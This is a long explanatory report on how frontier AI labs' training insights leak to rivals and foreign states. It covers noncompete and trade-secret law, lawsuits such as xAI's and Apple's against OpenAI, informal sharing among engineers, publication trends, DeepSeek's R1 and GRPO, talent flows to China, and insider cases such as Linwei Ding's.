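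In a fast-moving field, a year's delay does a lot to protect an insight. In the worked example, it would push the first carrier's average arrival from about 5 months to about 17. If the leader has one rival with equal computing power and methods improve threefold a year, the leak model then gives a lead of nearly seven months instead of two. This assumes the rival neither hears of the insight some other way nor discovers it independently, so the real gain would be smaller.

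The best evidence on how noncompetes affect movement comes from Michigan, which repealed its ban on them in 1985 as part of a wider reform of competition law, apparently without intending to. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to follow inventors from employer to employer, and compared the change in Michigan with the change in states that still did not enforce noncompetes. Job moves by Michigan inventors fell by about 8% relative to those in the other states. The drop was larger for inventors with skills specific to their company and for specialists in narrow technical fields.

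An 8% reduction would change the worked example only slightly, cutting the number of carriers from 2.5 to 2.3 a year and lengthening the average wait from 4.8 months to 5.2. But the Michigan figure averages over all inventors, including those who never signed a noncompete, and counts moves to every kind of employer. A company that required noncompetes from all its senior researchers and enforced them would presumably see a larger reduction. Frontier researchers are also the sort of specialists for whom the study found the larger effect.

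### Why lawsuits turn on files

Without noncompetes, a company in California has to rely on trade-secret law. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the company must show that it had a trade secret and took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. A secret held only in memory can qualify, and so can knowledge of what failed. The official commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, gives the example of costly research proving that a process will not work. But the only sign that a rival has used such knowledge is that it does not run the experiments that would have failed.

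Courts in some states have applied the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure" to secrets that employees carry in memory. The doctrine holds that a new job can be so similar to the old one that the employee could not do it without using the former employer's secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker Oats for several months because he knew PepsiCo's plans for competing drinks.

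California rejects the doctrine. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that the state's courts regard it as a way to impose a noncompete that the employee never signed. Under California law, neither possessing a secret nor being highly likely to use it in future is misappropriation. The federal act similarly does not let a judge bar someone from taking a job, and any conditions a judge places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

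xAI's suit against Xuechen Li, a former engineer, illustrates what a company can achieve when it has evidence of copying. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) cited his confidentiality agreement and the federal act, among other grounds. The company alleged that he had uploaded its entire source code to a personal account before he was due to join OpenAI.

Five days after xAI filed the suit, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices and online accounts for examination. It also barred him from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession was deleted. The order also prohibited any use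 of xAI's confidential information, which would include what Li remembered, but a forensic examiner can check only his devices and accounts.

xAI had much less success against OpenAI itself. In September 2025 it sued the company over eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, two of whom had allegedly copied material. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. In a passage quoted by the Daily Journal, she wrote that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself". She added that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of the former employees.

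Lin dismissed the amended case too, on June 15, 2026, and did not let xAI try again. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her view that asking candidates about past projects is routine in hiring. The decision means that an interview alone is weak evidence against the company that held it, though it doesn't make it lawful for a candidate to reveal secrets there. The ruling did not cover the separate suit against Li.

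Beck Reed Riden points out that the restraining order also weakened xAI's case against OpenAI. OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer after the order, and because he never started work there, xAI could not plausibly argue that OpenAI had used anything he took.

If the case had gone further, xAI would have had to prove that its secrets had shaped OpenAI's systems, which outsiders cannot inspect. Courts sometimes infer copying from the speed of a rival's progress. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), the self-driving car company WeRide showed that a competitor had demonstrated advanced driving abilities only ten weeks after a WeRide employee's last day. An expert testified that the competitor could not have developed them independently in that time, and the court granted an injunction. The argument would be harder to make about language models, because AI companies constantly release new capabilities and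 often reach similar results within months of each other.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, was filed in July 2026 and has gone better for the plaintiff so far. It mainly concerns consumer hardware. *OpenAI engineer's 'LOL' moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* (Gurman, 2026) recounts the central allegation, that an engineer kept an Apple laptop after he left, found a bug that gave him access to Apple's servers and downloaded confidential files while working for OpenAI. Apple also alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief used job interviews to gather information. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) describes claims that he used Apple's internal codenames to draw candidates out and asked them to bring prototypes. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says that Apple is treating ordinary job interviews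 as theft.

Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports that at an October hearing, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information. But he called Apple's request to inspect every device and repository holding its secrets a "huge ask". Just before the hearing, OpenAI accused an employee who had come from Apple and later returned there of sending more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. Apple said it had found no evidence of this.

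The companies will not go to trial until July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026). That is a year after the complaint, and if methods improve threefold a year, a training insight that leaked on the day of the complaint could be well out of date by the verdict, and damages would not restore the lead. Early orders like the one against Li can come in time, but a company needs evidence to get one, and so far that evidence has mostly been about files and devices.

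### The case for letting people move

Weak legal protection may also help the industry as a whole. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the law professor Ronald Gilson compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology corridor around Boston. Both were major centres of the electronics industry, but Silicon Valley adapted better as older products declined. An earlier explanation emphasized its open business culture. Gilson argued that this culture developed because California did not enforce noncompetes, whereas Massachusetts did.

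In Gilson's account, each company wants to keep its own staff while hiring freely from others. If every company kept its staff, none could hire from the others, and new ideas would stay where they began. California's rule, which dates from the 1870s and had nothing to do with technology, prevents companies from making that choice. Each company loses some secrets but learns some of its neighbours', and the region innovates faster. Trade-secret law doesn't undo this effect, because suits over what people know are expensive and hard to win.

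Gilson's comparison covers only two regions, which differed in many other ways. The Michigan study supports part of the argument, that enforcing noncompetes reduces movement, but it did not test whether movement makes a region more innovative. If Gilson is right, a company whose plan depends on keeping a lead still loses when know-how spreads, since its neighbours catch up sooner. But a national lead could grow if American laboratories learn from one another faster than their foreign rivals learn from them.

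That condition may not hold. The regional benefit depends on companies hiring from each other, but a foreign company can hire people trained in Silicon Valley and lose few of its own in return. Movement within the region also increases the number of people who could take an insight abroad. Suppose that each year one in 200 people who know an insight joins a foreign rival. If 50 people at one laboratory know it, the first such move takes four years on average. Once the insight has spread to 50 people at each of five laboratories, the average falls to less than ten months.

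## Conversations, publications and what products reveal

A laboratory can also leak know-how without anyone changing jobs or meaning harm. Its researchers talk to friends at rival companies and publish papers, and anyone can study its products.

### Conversations between rivals

A short conversation can pass on a valuable idea because the listener already knows almost everything else they need. If a researcher mentions over dinner that a technique failed in large training runs, a rival who was about to spend two months testing it can skip the test. A rival can also ask whether a technique held up at scale, and because the answer is yes or no, an awkward silence may be enough to reveal it.

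Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked human sources as the top threat to insights. One major risk was employees letting something slip in casual conversation, in a conference presentation or at a social event. The experts also rated human routes as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers in RAND's framework, roughly one person with a few days and $1,000. But human sources include bribery, extortion and planted job candidates as well as careless talk, so the ranking doesn't show how much careless talk matters on its own. The ranking also reflects judgments about what could happen, and nobody has published a count of actual leaks from AI companies.

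The best evidence on what engineers tell their rivals comes from the American steel industry. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), Eric von Hippel and his colleagues interviewed managers at 11 companies that ran minimills, plants that melt scrap steel in electric furnaces. Ten of the companies, the four largest and six chosen at random, routinely traded secret know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. The 11th, Quanex, did not. Von Hippel had added it because managers at other companies named it as an exception.

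An engineer with a problem would phone someone he had met at a conference. That person would help if he thought the answer wasn't vital to his own company and the caller was likely to be useful one day. Engineers didn't keep track of these favours, but they expected them to be returned. Some companies trained a competitor's workers free of charge.

Von Hippel explained this with a simple model. Let R be the profit a company makes from a piece of know-how that its trading partner also has, and let ΔR be the extra profit from keeping it from that partner. Two companies each start with one piece that the other lacks. Each ends up with 2R if they trade and R + ΔR if they don't, so trading is more profitable when R is larger than ΔR. If R is $10 million and ΔR is $2 million, each company makes $20 million by trading and $12 million by not trading.

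A company could earn still more, 2R + ΔR, by taking its partner's know-how and giving nothing back, which would leave the partner with only R. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to cheat although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Engineers who expect to need help again have a reason not to cheat.

A competent engineer could have worked out most of the know-how in the steel study alone, given time, so keeping it secret was worth little. Trading stopped when secrecy was worth more. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they shared freely with rivals, stopped when a competition for a big government contract approached, and resumed once somebody had won.

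A frontier laboratory that relies on its lead is in much the same position as an aerospace company before a contract award, except that the competition never ends. If the model is right, its researchers should still swap debugging tips but keep quiet about the main training methods. But individual engineers make these decisions, and they can misjudge what a secret is worth or care more about a friendship. One steel company earned an extra $140 a ton because only it could roll a particular shape, at a time when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make. It apparently lost that advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

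A larger survey suggests that such conversations were normal. Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, surveyed 294 technical managers in the same industry. In the period he asked about, 83% had given technical information to colleagues at other steel companies, and only 2% of those asked for information had never provided any. Companies whose employees took part also tended to perform better, though this could be because successful companies have more to trade.

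The economist Edwin Mansfield measured the speed of leaks in 1985, using data from 100 American companies. Rivals generally learned within about 12 to 18 months that a company had decided to develop something new, and within about a year they had detailed information about how a new product or process worked. Mansfield considered this leakage a loss to the innovator, while von Hippel suggested that much of it might be trade that benefited both sides.

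For a company with a lead, it matters which of them is right. Swapping equally useful insights need not shorten the lead, since both sides improve. But a follower that is months behind rarely has anything as valuable to offer, so most of what the leader's staff give away is probably a net loss. Mansfield's delay of about a year is an average for companies in the 1980s, and AI companies have matched each other's advances much faster.

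### From open papers to selective release

AI companies used to publish many of their best methods. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla finding in 2022. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its structure and the mix of text used in training. OpenAI withheld all of these from its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, along with the training method and the computing power used, citing competition and safety.

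Google DeepMind has since become more cautious too. According to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company now holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues before they can publish. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reported that the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

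In the leak model, a six-month embargo adds about two and a half months to a lead if methods improve threefold a year and rivals learn nothing during the embargo. The second condition is hard to meet because researchers waiting to publish still talk to people at conferences and over dinner with friends.

Publication seems to spread ideas faster than other routes. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a 2006 economics study, used citations to measure how long ideas took to pass from one company to another. The most common lag was 3.3 years for published science and 4.8 years for technology. Both figures include the time the second company needed to produce its own work, so they are a poor guide to how quickly an AI laboratory can read a paper and try the method. The comparison between them is more useful than the figures themselves.

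The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest measure of openness among AI companies, scores them out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build, release and monitor their models. The average score in the latest edition was 41, down from 58 the year before (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

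Some of the fall comes from changes to the scoring criteria, several of which the researchers made stricter. But companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing in 2025 how much computing power it used for training.

The total score is a poor guide to leakage, because many of the points are for things like usage policies, which would not help a rival train a model. The section on basic model information is more relevant, since it covers size and architecture. Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored zero in that section. DeepSeek scored only 32 overall, even though it had published one of the most useful training methods of the year.

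Much research still crosses borders openly. Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* describes a study by alphaXiv, a company that helps people follow AI papers. American and Chinese researchers, the study found, had worked together more often since 2018 than researchers from any other two countries. Microsoft, which has long run laboratories in China, shared credit with Chinese organizations on at least 92 important papers, and Meta did so on at least 28.

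Anyone can read a joint paper, so it gives the co-authors' countries no special access to its contents. But the co-authors may have passed on tacit knowledge during months of working together. The paper counts can't show how much of this happened, or whether any of it concerned methods the companies meant to keep secret.

American companies also learn from Chinese laboratories' papers. In February 2024, DeepSeek published a training procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the American chip company Nvidia later used to train one of its reasoning models. This exchange favours American companies when they publish little and read widely. The exchange would end if Chinese laboratories became as secretive as American ones.

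### What rivals learn from a working product

Even if a company publishes nothing about its methods, a successful product shows rivals which line of research pays off. Suppose a rival is considering a $50 million research programme that would be worth $300 million if it worked. If it puts the chance of success at 10%, the expected return is $30 million and it spends the money elsewhere. Then a competitor releases a product that plainly works this way. The rival still has to find the method and might fail, but if it now puts its chances at 60%, the expected return is $180 million and the programme is an easy choice. (The figures are invented.)

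OpenAI's o1, the first widely available reasoning model, had this effect when the company released a preview in September 2024. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, while GPT-4o solved 12%. The company explained that it had taught o1 to think at length before answering by using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. It also published charts showing that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and more time to think.

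OpenAI withheld o1's learning procedure, training problems, scoring method and size. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons, although its announcement included a few complete examples. Customers could also see how much hidden reasoning they were paying for, so they could measure how much the model used on different problems.

The charts were probably the most valuable part for competitors. A lab that had tried a little reinforcement learning and got modest results could now see that it was worth paying for much more.

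DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model ten weeks later, and the full R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek disclosed far more than OpenAI had. Anyone could download the weights, and the R1 paper described the training stage by stage.

The paper's most striking experiment was a version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took its existing V3 base model and trained it on problems with answers that a program could check, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. The program rewarded correct ones, with a smaller rule about layout, and GRPO then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

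advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The group average replaces a second large model that older procedures need, which saves a lot of computing.

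R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from about 16% to 71% during this training. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so for R1 itself DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and added further rounds of training. R1 scored about the same as the full version of o1.

DeepSeek also reported that two approaches had not worked for it: training a model to grade each step of the reasoning, and searching through a branching tree of possible steps. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on something like these. The paper therefore saved other laboratories some expensive failed experiments, as a new recruit can. DeepSeek did not publish its training data or its full training code, so other teams still had to assemble their own problems and make the system run reliably at scale.

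### Why outsiders can rarely identify a leak

Several groups were evidently close to the same idea as OpenAI, so the dates alone are not enough to conclude that DeepSeek obtained OpenAI's method. DeepSeek had published GRPO, and used it to train a model on mathematics, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, also published a method that used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

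DeepSeek probably also learned something from o1's release, and there had been earlier hints. Reuters reported in November 2023 that an OpenAI project called Q* was showing promise in mathematics, and in July 2024 that the company was working on reasoning under the name Strawberry. Distillation may also have contributed. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had some evidence of it, while DeepSeek later said it had not deliberately put OpenAI's outputs in its base model's training data. All of these explanations could be true, and no public evidence shows that a secret passed from an OpenAI employee to DeepSeek.

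A rival's speed in matching a new method is, by itself, weak evidence of a leak. Suppose a rival would match the method within four months 60% of the time with a leak and 40% of the time without one. A match within four months then multiplies the odds of a leak by only 1.5. Independent work can be quick even when the original discovery was slow. In a survey of 650 senior research managers cited by Schrader, most said competitors could duplicate a typical unpatented innovation in a reasonable time and for considerably less than the innovator had spent.

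The best evidence of independent discovery would be dated experiments from before the leader had the idea, or at least before anyone at the rival could have heard of it. A long record of failed attempts also helps, because a team that was given the answer can go more or less straight to it. Evidence of a leak would include details that the two methods share for no technical reason. Two good teams might both settle on reinforcement learning, but they are unlikely to choose the same odd threshold, make the same mistake or use the same internal name by chance. Records of a meeting shortly before the rival changed its approach would strengthen the case. To detect distillation, investigators would look for suspicious bulk requests in the leader's customer logs.

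The companies hold almost all this evidence. A court can order them to produce it, and an intelligence agency might obtain it in other ways, but people who read only papers and product announcements can't see it.

The uncertainty matters because it hides how much a company would gain from better secrecy. Suppose rivals obtain each insight after an average of four months. In one case, they would take eight months on average to discover it on their own, and leaks alone would also take eight. (If both happen at random, whichever comes first takes four months on average.) Stopping every leak would double the delay and, with threefold yearly progress, add about 1.6 months to the lead. In another case, discovery takes five months and leaks take 20. The average delay is again four months, but stopping every leak would raise it only to five and add less than two weeks to the lead. An outsider who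 sees only the four-month delay can't tell which case applies.

### The case for openness

Open publication lets researchers build on each other's work. Von Hippel cites the economist Robert Allen's study of ironmakers in England's Cleveland district between 1850 and 1875. Some of them published the designs and performance of their new furnaces, and furnaces became steadily more fuel-efficient over the period. Von Hippel suspected that the ironmakers kept their most valuable know-how for people who could offer something in return. If so, they too released information selectively. When DeepMind tightened its publication rules, the head of the European start-up Iris.ai warned that the change would stifle innovation, The Next Web reported.

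Another argument comes from computer security. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtained the whole system. Security researchers now generally accept that a design's flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that outside experts find and help fix many that its makers missed. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection.

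This is a good argument for letting outsiders examine an AI model's safeguards, but it works less well for training methods. A cipher's users can publish its design because they keep the key secret. The valuable part of an algorithmic insight is the design itself, so a company that publishes it has nothing left to withhold.

A company can allow outside scrutiny without publication by letting in a few evaluators under a confidentiality agreement, but then more people know its secrets. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, recounts a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for a large say over what outside evaluators could make public. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals. One proposal would have barred evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, and another would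 have had company staff watch them.

Only weeks earlier, both companies had promised to let reviewers work as they saw fit. Anthropic told Reuters that established partners decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details and lets reviewers disclose when it has made large cuts. These rules would protect training methods reasonably well, but they would also make it hard for readers to tell whether a company had removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

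People who want more secrecy reply that openness benefits everyone, including the rivals a leader is trying to stay ahead of. Aschenbrenner accepts in *Situational Awareness* that tighter security would slow American laboratories somewhat, but he thinks keeping their methods from China matters much more. His argument is strongest for a major advance that rivals would take years to find. If rivals will discover an advance within a few months anyway, a company that keeps it secret loses the help of outside researchers and gains little extra lead.

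A common compromise is to publish safety research but keep secret the methods that make models more capable. The two are hard to separate. Researchers developed and published reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to make AI systems do what people want, which is a safety problem. The same method later helped turn language models into successful commercial products.

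## Recruitment and infiltration by foreign states

A foreign government can learn a laboratory's methods through papers and gossip, but it can also target the people who know them. Companies in its country can hire researchers who want to return home, a state talent programme can pay them to come, or someone inside the laboratory can secretly pass on information.

| Route | How it starts | What it yields | Who can see it |
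|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful hiring | A job offer, often through a conference or old classmates | Skill, judgement and whatever the researcher remembers | Almost anyone, because the new employer or its papers name the researcher |
| Talent programme | An invitation or application, with a grant attached | The same, sometimes part-time while the researcher keeps a post abroad | The sponsoring state, and others if the researcher discloses it |
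| Covert insider | An approach by a foreign official or go-between, or the insider's own initiative | Current files, recordings and answers to specific questions | Nobody, unless the employer detects it |

It is legal to take a job in another country and to accept a government grant to move there. A person breaks the law by taking confidential material, hiding a second employer they had a duty to disclose, or secretly working for a foreign state.

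### How many researchers move to China

Chinese companies recruit openly. ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to attract researchers who might return to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

The best figures on how many accept come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The study began with 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were at American institutions that year. In 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

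About 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate have historically stayed long term, so six years of worsening relations don't seem to have changed much for this group. The sample is small, so even if it is representative, the true share moving to China could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

Ten departures in six years is about 1.7% a year. Sheehan and Zhuang also report that 27% of the researchers at American institutions in 2019 had earned their first degree in China. These figures imply that about one in 210 top researchers in the United States moves to China each year by this route, close to the one in 200 assumed in the earlier example of regional job-hopping spreading insights abroad.

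But five of the ten became professors, and only four are known to have started companies or taken senior jobs at large ones. If that share is typical, and 50 people at a laboratory know an insight, the first of them would join a Chinese company after about 11 years on average. With 1,000 people, it would take about six months. This assumes that laboratory staff leave at the same rate as the people in the sample, many of whom were students or academics in 2019. Younger researchers may return more often. One doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 30% of the AI researchers they knew went back.

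Newer figures seem to show a much more dramatic shift. In September 2026 Carnegie China, the Endowment's China centre, found that China employed 40.6% of top AI researchers in 2025, up from 27.1% in 2022. The American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Peking and Tsinghua universities now top the ranking of these researchers' employers, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026).

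Shares like these can change without anybody leaving the United States. Suppose there are 100 top researchers, 46 of them in the United States and 27 in China. If China adds 30, the United States adds 2 and the rest of the world adds 8, the American share falls to 34% and the Chinese share rises to 41%, almost exactly the published figures. The Information attributes the change mainly to Chinese researchers increasingly staying home to work, and those who have never worked at an American laboratory can't bring back its secrets.

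Researchers at the Hoover Institution traced the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that more than half had never held a position outside China. They concluded that visa limits and export controls alone can no longer close the talent gap (Hsiao, 2026, *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*).

The Hoover Institution also found that most of the DeepSeek authors who had trained in the United States returned home, while Sheehan and Zhuang found that only a tenth of their sample did. The two results are compatible because the studies selected researchers at different points in their careers. Hoover's sample, drawn from DeepSeek papers, leaves out nearly everyone who settled in the United States.

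### What the 30-to-one figure compares

A third statistic makes China look far less attractive. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite journey. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) traces the figure to Carnegie's analysis of NeurIPS papers, but says that the one researcher moved "from the United States to China", which could mean a Chinese researcher going home.

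The Times's wording, in an article about foreign recruits, suggests a different comparison, between Chinese researchers working in the United States and Americans working in China. This comparison counts people by where they were in 2025, not by whether they moved that year. A Chinese researcher who trained in California and then returned to Beijing would not be counted in either group. The ratio therefore shows that China attracts few Americans, but it does not measure how many Chinese researchers return or what they know.

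IANS also reports that the study's lead author, Damien Ma, said the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had risen over three years. He presumably meant their share of the American research workforce, since more Chinese researchers are staying in China. If so, American laboratories now depend more on Chinese talent even though they attract a smaller part of it.

### Why a few senior people matter

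A low return rate can still matter if the people who return are unusually influential. One of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Wu Yonghui spent about 17 years at Google and was a vice-president at Google DeepMind before he joined ByteDance in 2025 to lead its basic AI research. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI, and Tencent made him its chief AI scientist later in 2025. Nobody has publicly accused any of them of taking confidential material.

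A senior researcher usually knows the results of several projects and has the authority to act on them. A junior engineer who remembers that an approach failed in large training runs has to persuade a manager at the new company, who may want to run the experiment anyway. A new head of research who knows the same thing can cancel the project immediately and give its chips to a more promising one. Young Chinese companies may also learn more from each recruit than established American ones would, if the earlier findings on semiconductor engineers hold for AI researchers.

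Some of what returnees bring was never secret. Yang's best-known doctoral research was published, and he finished it years before the current generation of reasoning models, so Moonshot gained a very good scientist more than another company's methods. Wu and Yao left frontier laboratories much more recently and would have known more that was confidential, though a recruit's inside knowledge goes out of date as the former employer's methods improve.

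A covert insider causes a more lasting problem, because someone who stays at the laboratory and reports every month can keep the leak delay near one month until the employer notices. In the earlier model, a company with a fivefold hardware advantage and methods that improve threefold a year would then have a lead of about seven and a half months, compared with 12 months if the delay were one year. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that the insider sees every important insight and that the rival can use each one immediately.

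### State talent programmes

Many governments pay to attract scientists. China's best-known scheme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered researchers working abroad high salaries, laboratory funding and help with housing. US Senate investigators reported in 2019 that it had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017. Some participants moved to China full time, while others kept their American jobs and spent part of the year at a Chinese institution.

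The part-time arrangement caused most of the legal trouble. A professor with two laboratories may owe each employer the rights to the same invention, and American funding agencies require applicants to disclose foreign support. The Senate investigators found contracts whose secrecy terms encouraged recruits to hide the second post. After American scrutiny increased in 2018, Chinese institutions stopped publicizing the programme and its recruits. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, about $420,000 to $700,000 at the time.

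The best study of what such a programme achieves concerns academics. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang (2023) found in *Science* that the Young Thousand Talents scheme attracted very good young scientists, but generally not the very best. Recruits later led more papers than similar scientists who stayed abroad, largely because they had bigger teams and more money. The study can't show how much confidential know-how also changed hands, because published papers are a poor measure of secrets.

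Andrew Lohn, who leads a team studying AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission in April that China had "tempted or coerced" AI researchers (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He cited the Thousand Talents recruitment program as an example of temptation. For coercion, he cited Operation Fox Hunt, in which Chinese agents press people abroad to return, sometimes by threatening their relatives. Fox Hunt is weaker evidence about AI researchers, because its publicly documented targets are mostly alleged fugitives and political critics.

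Lohn also argued that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, whereas Chinese companies mainly want wide adoption and offer cheap models that are good enough for many purposes. Stealing the newest training method matters less for that goal. But he thought China's incentive to steal was growing, because leading models now give an advantage in cyberattacks and companies keep some of them from the public. He listed algorithms and tacit knowledge for training among the things China may want to steal, along with weights and chips.

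### Linwei Ding's files from Google

The clearest court case about an AI insider is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information and uploaded them to a personal account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The indictment alleged that he pasted material into the notes application on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. Meanwhile, he discussed a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founded another. According to the indictment, Google didn't notice suspicious uploads until December 2023, about 19 months after the first ones.

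In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Trade-secret theft requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner, while economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body connected to one. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he said he would help China build computing infrastructure that matched international standards.

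On August 20, 2026, the trial judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The judge upheld the theft convictions but called the scheme "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and found too little evidence that Ding had knowingly worked with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing the remaining convictions.

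Two months after the ruling, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* describes them as his business network. Sanctions don't require a criminal conviction, so they don't reverse the judge's finding about espionage.

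Ding's case shows that one engineer could take a large amount of AI know-how over many months without the company noticing. The judge found the evidence that a state directed him too weak. Most of the files described Google's specialized chips and the software that links thousands of them into a training system. That know-how is useful for training large models, but much of it falls outside RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight. No public evidence shows that a Chinese laboratory used it to improve a model.

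### The recorder at OpenAI

A more recent case involves suspected eavesdropping on conversations, but the central allegations remain unproved. On about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says the company dated the recorder's installation to about two days earlier. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025.

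Prosecutors charged the former OpenAI engineer with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications. They say security cameras recorded him on several dates near a room where he had no authority to attend meetings. Those meetings often covered unpublished research and technical progress. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* also reports an allegation that he used his wife's AI chatbot account to find out how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card.

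The government suggests a foreign link mainly in a memo arguing that Alfozan might flee. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he replied he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He also had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12, for a trip he described as parental leave. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official booked a later flight for Alfozan's family.

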